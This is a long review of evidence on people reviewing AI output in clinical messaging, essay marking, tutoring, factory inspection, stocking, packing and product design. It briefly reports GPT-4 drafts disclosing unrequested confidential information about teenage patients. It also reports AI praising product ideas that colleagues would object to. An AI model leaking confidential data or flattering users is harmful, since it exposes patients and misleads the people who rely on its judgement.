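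The amount of text a doctor changes in a draft is a poor measure of the errors she catches. She can rewrite the greeting, make the tone warmer and still leave a wrong dose in place. The most serious errors may also be rare. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test on messages about teenage patients, in which GPT-4 disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. At that rate, a doctor could approve dozens of drafts without seeing such an error.

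Human checking reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care. That result may not carry over to language models, because their mistakes tend to read smoothly, whereas a misheard word often makes a sentence odd. Omissions are even harder to notice, since the reviewer sees no faulty text.

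There is better evidence that doctors can improve a draft. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of answers to 15 questions that patients or relatives might ask in intensive care at the end of life. Physicians wrote one set, GPT-5 wrote another, and the third was GPT-5's drafts revised by other physicians. Thirty doctors and nurses rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

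| Median rating | Physician alone | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 draft revised by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Fifteen people from outside health care also found the revised answers the most empathetic. By these ratings, the revised answers were better than those from physicians or the model alone, which fits the better results for open-ended writing in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. But only seven physicians wrote or revised answers, and none did both, so the difference may partly reflect who wrote better. The study also had no physicians revise a colleague's draft, and a second pass by anyone might have improved the answers.

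The raters also agreed very little about medical validity (intraclass correlation of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their scores are weak evidence of whether a revised answer still contains a mistake. A more direct test is to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remain in the answers doctors send, as Qazi and colleagues did with diagnostic advice.

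## Teachers and tutors working with AI

Doctors can often check a diagnosis against a later test, but an essay has no true mark independent of markers' judgement. Studies of AI marking therefore usually measure agreement with a human marker, which counts every disagreement against the program, even when the program's mark is fairer. Tutoring has a clearer standard because pupils can take a test afterwards, though the result may depend on how soon they take it.

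### Scoring an essay against a rubric

A *rubric* lists the criteria for a piece of work and describes what earns each level of marks. A language model usually receives the essay, the rubric and instructions. It can then give a mark directly, score each criterion separately, or choose a grade band and then a mark within it. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, then tested that prompt on the rest. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric.

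Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of British psychology degrees in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. At Cambridge, the best model's correlation with the human marks was 0.67, well within that range. At Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, the models were near the bottom of the range or below it. No model was best at all three universities.

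Correlation also does not show whether marks are too high or too low. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared several models with teaching assistants at grading student projects out of 100.

| Model | Correlation with assistants' marks | Average difference from assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | 41 lower |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | 10 lower |
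| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | 48 lower |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 6 lower |

The model whose marks best tracked the assistants' was also one of the harshest. The models were given a slightly different rubric and no report on whether the students' code ran, which may explain some of the harshness. Models can also give higher marks than humans do. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that the AI's marks on handwritten university exams correlated at 0.97 with the human marker's and were 0.68 marks higher on average. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found that GPT and Llama models overmarked short or underdeveloped essays.

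A school can correct a constant difference between a program's marks and its teachers' marks by adding or subtracting marks, provided it has compared the two first. The main error that Corsi and colleagues found is harder to correct, because all three models marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. Averaging the models' marks did not remove this error because all three shared it.

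### A borderline grade

Suppose the marks in a course have a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between any two markers is 0.7. Different markers' scores for the same essay then have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.7), or about 5.5. In Britain, 70 earns a First, the highest class of degree. About 36% of markers would give less than 70 to an essay that would average 72 over many markers, compared with about 1% for an essay that would average 82.

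Now suppose a program halves the distance between every essay's mark and the course average of 62. It gives the 72 essay a 67. A teacher who would have given 72 on her own, but moves halfway towards the program's mark, ends at 69.5, and the student misses the First. The student keeps the First only if the teacher moves no more than two-fifths of the way. Disagreement between human markers raises some borderline students' marks and lowers others', but this program lowers every mark above the average and raises every mark below it. It gives an essay worth 36, a clear fail, a passing mark of 49.

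*Reliability of Claude Code* recommends that AI should not replace the instructor for students near a grade boundary. A school could apply this by sending a teacher every essay that the program marks within two points of 70. But with the program in this example, those essays are worth between 74 and 82. The program gives essays worth 70 to 74 a mark of 66 to 68, so no teacher would see them.

### Teachers who see a wrong mark

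*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct an incorrect score. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece each reviewed a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. In the harsh version, work that deserved 8 points had a score of 5.

According to Silicon Canals, teachers who thought a person had given the harsh score settled on marks that were about 1.4 points off the correct one on average. The gap was 22% larger for teachers who thought an AI had given it (The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*), which makes it about 1.7 points. Teachers therefore corrected roughly 54% of the error when they attributed the score to a person and 44% when they attributed it to an AI. Most of the remaining error was not due to the AI label.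 *The harsh verdict gets a pass* reports that the label made no measurable difference when the wrong score was too generous.

The work came with ticks and crosses, so teachers could find the right mark with simple arithmetic. They couldn't do this with an essay, where a wrong mark might sway them more. But the teachers were answering a short survey in which no student's grade was at stake, and they might take more care with their own classes.

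Students' complaints provide another check on harsh marks. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* describes classes in which students could ask a person to regrade any short answer. Requests were about one percentage point more common for answers marked by people than for those marked by AI. But no student asked for a regrade because a mark was too high, so complaints would not reveal that a program overmarks weak work.

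One way to keep AI from influencing grades is to let it help only with the comments. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a field experiment with 11 teaching assistants, AI-drafted feedback appeared only after the assistants had finished grading.

FeedbackWriter, a system described in the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, gives the AI a larger role. It judges an essay against each rubric item, highlights the relevant passage and suggests a comment, which a teaching assistant can accept, edit or discard. The assistants agreed with 88% of its judgements, which could mean that it was accurate or that they deferred to it. A randomised trial with 354 students provides better evidence, because it measured how well they revised their essays. Students given AI-assisted feedback improved more than those given feedback from people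 alone, by about as much as moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

### Judging the output of AI-writing detectors

An AI-writing detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and a teacher then has to decide whether to accuse the student. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students submit AI-written essays against the rules, and a detector flags 80% of those essays and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 80 guilty students and 18 innocent ones, so nearly one in five flagged students would be innocent. If only 20 of the 1,000 students had submitted AI-written essays, more than half of those flagged would be innocent.

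In the first case, a flag gives odds of 80 to 18, so a teacher who wants to be 99% sure before acting (odds of 99 to 1) needs further evidence that is about 22 times as likely to come from a guilty student as from an innocent one. Her own impression that the essay sounds like AI is not enough, because she is probably reacting to the same smooth phrasing as the detector. Earlier drafts, the document's editing history and a conversation about the essay are more independent of the detector, although an anxious student may explain honest work badly.

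False positives also accumulate. An honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has a 55% chance of at least one false flag if the detector's errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose natural style resembles a model's will trigger the detector repeatedly. A few students may therefore receive most of the false flags, and a teacher who treats a second flag as confirmation of the first is counting the same evidence twice.

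Even a correct flag may not settle whether a student broke the rules. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of British undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. Some of that use, such as asking for criticism of a draft, may be allowed, and the detector cannot show what the student did or what the school permits.

### Tutors who approve the AI's messages

In tutoring, a reviewer has seconds rather than days to respond. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on Eedi's mathematics website. The trial ran in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the website gave either a prewritten hint or a text chat. It randomly assigned each chat to a human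 tutor working alone or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor, who could approve, edit or replace every message before the pupil saw it.

The 17 tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including drafts with edits of only one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44% of edits). LearnLM kept generating probing questions after pupils had lost patience, and tutors edited the drafts to let pupils move on. Another 20% of edits changed the tone.

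The team reports only five factual errors, or 0.1% of drafts. But it found them by reviewing the 926 messages that tutors had changed, so the figure leaves out any errors in drafts that tutors approved unchanged.

| Share of pupils succeeding | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
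| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chats with LearnLM and with human tutors both worked clearly better than hints for correcting the original mistake. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit is less certain (95% credible interval −1.4 to 12.4). The same tutors worked in both conditions, and some said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM, which could have narrowed the gap.

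Because the trial had no group in which LearnLM worked unsupervised, it cannot show whether the tutors' edits helped pupils learn, had no effect, or removed questions that would have helped pupils despite frustrating them a little. LearnLM also received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, which a history or literature teacher could rarely provide.

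### Tutor CoPilot

Tutor CoPilot, an earlier system, offered suggestions to human tutors while leaving them in charge of the conversation. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports that pupils whose tutors had access to the system were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. The system cost about $20 per tutor a year. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes that the gains were largest for the least experienced tutors, as one would expect if the AI supplied techniques that experienced tutors already knew.

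AI assistance does not always help weaker teachers. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant for work such as planning lessons and writing materials. Their students felt less motivated, and the students of teachers who were weaker before the trial also scored lower on final exams. The results may differ from CoPilot's because a tutor using CoPilot still has to respond to the pupil in front of her, while a teacher can use a generated lesson without thinking much about the class.

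### Three trials in 2026

In three large trials published in 2026, pupils talked to the AI directly, without anyone approving its messages first. The teacher's role varied widely.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, reports a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers set the goals of each lesson and wrote starter prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, and the teacher led a discussion and summed up. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy's practice exercises with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and questions but not answers. Pupils used the program in daily remedial sessions with a teacher present, but decided whether to ask Khanmigo for help. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which instructors at the University of Maryland would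 add a GPT-4o assistant to their course websites. Instructors selected the materials it drew on, and students could choose whether to use it.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms | Remedial pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial sessions, often with other software | Courses without the assistant |
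| Use of the AI | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | Median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 on a mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test | −0.37 in final grades within the same course |

The result from Sierra Leone is positive but imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Pupils who started ahead gained more. The estimated gain was about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one standard deviation below. Teachers in the comparison group had the same training, but their pupils continued with ordinary lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of devices, pair work, discussion and Gemini.

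In Tennessee, pupils with access to Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on other studies. They messaged Khanmigo too rarely for it to have made much difference. The median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

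The Maryland result is harder to explain. Grades across all the courses fell by 0.29 standard deviations, an estimate that narrowly misses statistical significance, and recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. But as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, only 15% of students used the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the whole drop in grades came from the students who used it, their grades would have fallen by nearly two standard deviations on average, which isn't believable for a tool that many of them opened once.

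Offering an assistant may have changed how instructors taught or how students used other AI tools. The result could also be due to chance, because with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could move the average considerably. The trial is also weak evidence about tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying one.

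### Whether the teacher made the difference

The results varied with the teacher's role. Pupils gained most where teachers built lessons around the AI, gained a little where teachers supervised practice, and were worse off where they were left to use it as they liked. The LearnLM Team says the Sierra Leonean teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study consistent with this, in which teachers in Arizona middle schools chose the problems for Goblins, another AI mathematics tutor. Half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week. They scored higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less, but they may simply have been more motivated.

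The three trials also differ in the pupils' age and country, the AI model, the comparison group, the length and the measure of success. Any of these could account for the pattern. For example, the AI may have helped more in Sierra Leone because qualified teachers were scarce there, while many Tennessee pupils in the comparison group already had practice software.

A better test would keep the AI the same and vary only the human role. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials that come close. Children were given an AI reading program to use either on their own or with an adult who encouraged them but did not teach. Nearly half of those on their own never used it. The adult raised engagement by 71–80%, but use stayed low, and Oreopoulos and Low report that achievement did not rise. So encouragement alone may not be enough. The trials leave open whether a teacher who plans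 the lesson around the AI would do better.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports giving teachers more control. Instructors developed AI tools for problems in their classes, and learning improved, in contrast to the Maryland trial of a ready-made assistant. But the trial was too small to distinguish between the tools, and it did not compare instructors' own designs with a standard one.

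### Missing comparisons and later learning

Few education studies measure the AI alone, the person alone and the two together, so few can test for complementarity. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) measured all three, but with only 15 markers and 50 essays. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains, which makes it more important to find out whether a supervising tutor adds anything. To detect a five-point benefit from supervision in a trial like LearnLM's, researchers would need roughly 1,400 chats with supervision and 1,400 without, and more if chats with the same pupil tend to have similar outcomes.

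Success during a lesson can also be a poor guide to what pupils retain. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam without it. Gains in a lesson can also shrink on a broader test. *Tutor CoPilot* estimated that its four-point gain in topic mastery might raise year-end test scores by only 0.024 standard deviations after a full year.

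*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 6,000 middle-school pupils a week after they had practised mathematics with or without AI. The most promising gains came when the software combined AI help with a requirement to master each exercise before moving on, but these gains were only marginally significant and appeared mostly on material the pupils had practised. There is less evidence about longer periods. The Tennessee trial ran for two years, but its first-year effect was too small for Oreopoulos and Low to tell whether any of it lasted through the summer.

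## Industrial inspection, process control, logistics and product design

Industry often has a true answer against which to judge both the AI and its reviewer. Whether a circuit board works is easier to settle than whether an essay deserves a First, because someone can test the board. The answer may come within seconds, when a box turns out to be too small, or after years, when a customer's oven fails.

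### A camera, a worker and a circuit board

Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, describe how electronics factories inspect circuit boards.

1. A machine solders the components onto the board.
2. A camera system photographs the board and measures each soldering spot, for instance how far a component has shifted or turned.
3. Software compares the measurements with limits that a test engineer has set.
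4. Boards within the limits go on to the next stage of production. The others go to a worker at an inspection station.
5. The worker confirms the defect or overrules the camera.

The worker at the station checks only the boards the camera flags, and so can correct its false alarms but not its misses. In the production data that Pfab and Rothering analysed, about 99% of the flags were false alarms.

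A program that learns from past verdicts can reduce the number of flags a worker has to check by clearing those it rates as false. Pfab and Rothering wanted such a program to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and let through no more than 1% of the real defects. They trained several models on the first half of a production record, and two met both targets, on average, on data set aside from the same period. On the second half, which stood in for later production, both models let through 5% to 15% of the real defects from the start.

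Among 10,000 flags with 100 real defects, the target allows one missed defect, but these models would have missed between 5 and 15. Production had changed over time, and a test on randomly chosen old records could not reveal the effect of this change. Spot checks would be slow to reveal the decline in live use, as with cleared mammograms. If the program cleared 60% of the false alarms and a tenth of the defects, a reviewer would have to recheck about 600 cleared flags to find one defect.

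### Escapes and false rejects

An *escape* is a defective part that inspectors accept, and a *false reject* is a sound part that they turn away. Both are common without automation. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the error rate of most inspection tasks at 20% to 30% and reports that escapes usually outnumber false rejects.

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* found the opposite balance among 82 inspectors of parts for nuclear weapons. They caught 85% of the defective parts but also rejected 35% of the good ones. At these rates, if 1% of 10,000 parts were defective, inspectors would catch 85 of the 100 defective parts and reject 3,465 good ones. Using the inspectors' confidence to decide which parts needed another inspection did not improve the results much. People who delegated images to an AI had a similar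 problem, since they were poor at judging where they needed help.

A false reject costs a repeat test, a repair or the part itself. An escape may cost a recall or an injury. If a false reject costs *R* and an escape costs *E*, rejecting a part is cheaper on average when its chance of being defective exceeds

*R* / (*R* + *E*).

If an escape costs 99 times as much as a false reject, the threshold is 1%. The right threshold also differs between stages of the line. Checking a false flag from the camera takes the worker only a few seconds, so a setting at which 99% of flags are false may be sensible. When the worker rejects a board, the factory has to repair or scrap it, so rejecting a board requires much stronger evidence than flagging one.

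### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether inspectors do better when software shows them where it has found something suspicious. Forty-eight workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland took part in 2021. Each judged 200 photographs of electronic products, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from the software, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map highlighting suspicious areas of the photograph. In a similar task in 2024, 113 American radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions.

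The published averages imply the figures in the last two columns.

| | Defects or lesions caught | False alarms among sound cases | All cases judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 82.0% | 4.8% | 7% |
| Factory workers, score and heat map | 93.0% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Factory software alone | 92.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Radiologists, score only | 90.4% | 32% | 29% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 90.4% | 23% | 21% |
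| X-ray software alone | 71.4% | 7% | 10% |

Factory workers with heat maps did slightly better than the software alone, while those with only the score did much worse. The heat maps made workers more likely to follow the software when it was right (98.6% against 93.5%) and to overrule it when it was wrong (96.9% against 86.4%). Few changes to a review improve both rates. But the software made only five errors on the 200 photographs, so the figures for overruling it depend on those five products.

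The radiologists' results are less clear. Heat maps made them follow correct scores more often (82.1% against 72.4% without them) but overrule wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The difference between the radiologists and the factory workers may arise because a factory worker can check the highlighted spot against the picture of a faultless product, which is harder to do with a shadow on an X-ray.

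Whether the radiologists and the software achieved complementarity depends on the measure. Senoner and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which radiologists with heat maps scored 83.8% and the software 82.2%. But the radiologists made about twice as many errors in total as the software. They found more lesions but raised about five extra false alarms for each additional lesion, so their review was worthwhile if missing a lesion is more than five times as bad as raising a false alarm.

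Neither experiment had a group working without AI, so they cannot show how much the software helped. Defects were also far more common than on a real production line.

### Inspection systems in use in 2026

Newer factory reports cover speed more than missed defects. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Silverline, a Turkish kitchen appliance maker. A robot arm moves a camera over each cooker hood, software marks possible defects on a screen, and an operator decides whether to accept the hood. The time per hood fell from 82 seconds to 61. The software was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook lit button icons for defects.

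The developers considered this accuracy acceptable because the operator looks at every flagged area. This check catches false alarms but not defects the software misses. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the product 82% less often than before, so they had fewer chances to notice an unflagged defect. The system may still catch more defects than operators did alone, but Ünal and colleagues report no escape rates for either.

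Factories can also reduce false alarms by using what their inspectors already know. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), image-recognition models wrongly rejected 576 of every 1,000 good components. Interpreting the models' detections with rules based on the factory's procedures and acceptance criteria reduced false rejects to 109 per 1,000, and the system still caught all 104 defective components in the test. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could be nearly 3%.

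Ford's system is much larger. It has performed 150 million inspections, according to WardsAuto (2026), and allows workers to correct an assembly error before it spreads to other vehicles. In Hangzhou, where smartphones on brackets photograph chassis components, Ford says the system inspected 840,000 components and caught nearly 100 potential defects. That is about one in 8,400, rare enough that a human inspector would be likely to miss many of them. The count does not show how many defects the system missed.

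Ford has also hired 350 veteran engineers, partly to get more out of its AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it" and that the company had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* credits the hiring with helping Ford to the top of a 2026 ranking of new-car quality. The ranking covers whole cars, so it does not isolate the engineers' contribution from that of the cameras or Ford's other changes.

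### Supervising an automated plant

See and colleagues point out that people cannot usefully search for defects when only one product in a million is defective. Factories watch the process instead, because a shift in its average measurements makes defects more likely even before anyone finds one.

In a refinery, hundreds of automatic controllers run at once. Each measures a quantity, such as the level of liquid in a vessel, compares it with a target and adjusts a valve. Operators in a control room set the targets, follow trends on their screens, respond to alarms and take manual control of a valve when its controller works badly. A separate safety system shuts down equipment if a measurement passes a dangerous limit. Most of this automation is not AI, because the controllers apply fixed formulas and an alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a limit that an engineer has chosen.

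The American standard ANSI/ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so a message that needs no response should not be an alarm. Companies that follow the standards have to monitor their alarm rates against targets. The standards suggest target rates per operator, but these are not legal limits.

| Alarms in ten minutes | Meaning |
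|---|---|
| About 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| About 2 | The most an operator can manage over a long period |
| More than 10 | An alarm flood |

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how far a plant can exceed these figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported its investigation in *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997). Lightning started a fire that morning and disturbed several parts of the refinery. During the recovery, a valve that should have let liquid out of a vessel stayed shut, while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in and overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the lightning, a corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

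In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. Most of the plant's alarms were high priority, so the priorities could not help them choose which to answer first. No screen gave an overview of the process. Comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have revealed the shut valve, but the operators had to do this from separate displays while answering alarms.

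The automation contained no AI. The operators were busy and alert, but they were treating the symptoms of a fault that their main source of information hid. More vigilance would not have solved the problem, because they needed evidence independent of the valve's own signal to find the fault.

### Overriding stock and packing algorithms

A planner may make thousands of small decisions a week about an algorithm's recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that letting merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts override the stocking tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool had little sales history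 for the growing products, so the merchants' knowledge of the market added information, while the sales records for older products already reflected most of what the merchants knew.

An override adds *private information* if it reflects something relevant that the algorithm doesn't have, and *noise* if it reflects a hunch, a recent bad experience or a wish to do something. Suppose a planner adjusts the sales forecasts for 100 products. For ten of them, she knows about a promotion that will change sales by 50 units, and she estimates its effect to within about 20 units. She knows nothing extra about the other 90 but still moves each forecast by about 10 units. The result in squared errors, the usual standard for forecasts, is as follows.

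- The informed changes remove 10 × (50² − 20²) = 21,000.
- The uninformed changes add 90 × 10² = 9,000.

Her overrides help overall, but they would help more if she left the 90 alone. If she knew about promotions for only three products, her overrides would remove 6,300 and add 9,700, so the company would be better off without them.

The arithmetic fits what Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a study of more than 60,000 forecasts, mostly from ordinary statistical software, at four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. People probably make large changes only when they have a definite reason. Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests some were wishful thinking.

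*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined packing at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where an algorithm selects the box and the arrangement of items. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower on average. Sometimes they had better information, such as seeing that a soft item would fold. At other times they used a larger box because the prescribed arrangement was too difficult or tedious.

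An instruction that nobody can follow is a flaw in the algorithm, even if it is the best solution in theory. The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance instead of forbidding the departures. In a randomised experiment, switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

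Experience may help workers tell useful AI guidance from noise. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Those who received AI guidance on where to find products picked items 3.3% faster and had 3.8% fewer refunds. Less experienced shoppers relied on the guidance more but did not consistently do better, while experienced ones combined it more effectively with their own judgement on complicated trips. The researchers could randomly assign guidance but not experience, so shoppers who stayed in the job may have been better at it from the start.

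### Choosing among product ideas

In product design, the reviewer often has to choose between several promising ideas instead of correcting a single answer. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied this with 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial employee, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Participants proposed five ideas for a real problem from their own part of the business, then picked one and developed it in detail. Experts rated the quality of each solution without knowing how it had been produced.

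| | Quality compared with working alone without AI, in standard deviations | Solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs' gains from adding AI were not statistically significant in either average quality (*p* = 0.24) or the share of top solutions (*p* = 0.19).

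AI helped at the first stage by raising the average quality of the five ideas, but it did not help people choose among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average because they had a better set to choose from.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to praise ideas that a human colleague would object to, and that people may understand an idea less well if they did not develop it themselves. Many participants submitted solutions in which the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and the researchers had not planned the comparison of choices as a main test.

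People's choices in the experiment were better than random, which is some support for leaving selection to them. No AI made the selection independently, so the results do not show whether people choose better than AI. The experiment also had no solutions produced by AI alone, so it cannot test for complementarity.

### Feedback, stoppages and private information

Inspection, process control, logistics and product design differ in how soon the reviewer learns the result, how much time or money it takes to stop and check, and what information the reviewer has that the AI lacks.

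| | Feedback | Cost of a stop | Information the machine may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting parts | Days for a false reject, months or never for an escape | Low for one part, high for the whole line | A recent change in materials or equipment |
| Running a plant | Seconds to hours | Very high | Noises, smells and reports from colleagues on site |
| Stocking shops | Weeks or months | Low | Local events and new products |
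| Packing boxes | Immediate | A few seconds | The feel and true shape of the items |
| Designing products | Months or years | Low at the idea stage | Customers' habits and past failures |

Packing has the most favourable conditions for human judgement, but workers' departures from the algorithm slowed it down on average. Private information is useful only in the cases where someone has it, and it no longer gives people an advantage once engineers build it into the machine, as they did with the factory's inspection rules. People can still add information that nobody has recorded yet.

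People are more likely to keep a plant running when stopping it is expensive. The Health and Safety Executive found that staff at Milford Haven had tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. Rebuilding after the explosion cost about £48 million. If a needless shutdown had cost £480,000, stopping would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of such an explosion was above 1%, even without counting the danger to people. But the loss from a shutdown is visible even when nobody can show that it prevented an explosion.

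Slow or missing feedback makes it hard to learn when to override an algorithm. A packer sees immediately that the items do not fit, but a merchant who orders extra stock never sees what the algorithm's order would have earned. A company can measure what the algorithm's orders earn by following them for a random sample of products, as in the car-parts experiment. This is harder in product design because most rejected ideas never reach a shop. Even at Procter & Gamble, ideas were judged by expert opinion rather than sales.

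## What relying on AI does to skill

Planners and packers who override an algorithm well usually learned how by doing the work themselves. Once a machine does most of that work, an experienced person may lose the skill (deskilling), and a beginner may never acquire it. Someone who still has the skill may try less hard when the machine is off. All three lead to poor work without the machine, but the remedies differ. Practice can restore a lost skill, a beginner needs teaching, and someone who is trying less hard needs a reason to try harder.

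### Separating loss, missed learning and low effort

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that researchers have to test people without AI before and after a period of using it. The later tests should include new problems and come after a delay, because good work done with the tool is not evidence of learning. Researchers also need a comparison group that worked without AI over the same period, as these invented scores show.

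| | Unaided score before | Unaided score after |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, with AI | 80 | 72 |
| Experienced, without AI | 80 | 80 |
| Beginners, with AI | 50 | 60 |
| Beginners, without AI | 50 | 70 |

The scores of the experienced people who used AI fell by eight points. The beginners who used it improved, but only half as much as the beginners who didn't. A study that followed only the beginners with AI would show their improvement, but not that it was smaller than the improvement without AI.

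To separate ability from effort, researchers could repeat the final test with a large reward for accuracy. If the experienced group went straight back to 80, they would still have the skill. If they stayed at 72 and recovered only after weeks of practice, they would have lost it. Researchers should also assign AI by person rather than by day, because habits formed on a day with AI may carry over to the next day without it.

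### Two studies of colonoscopy

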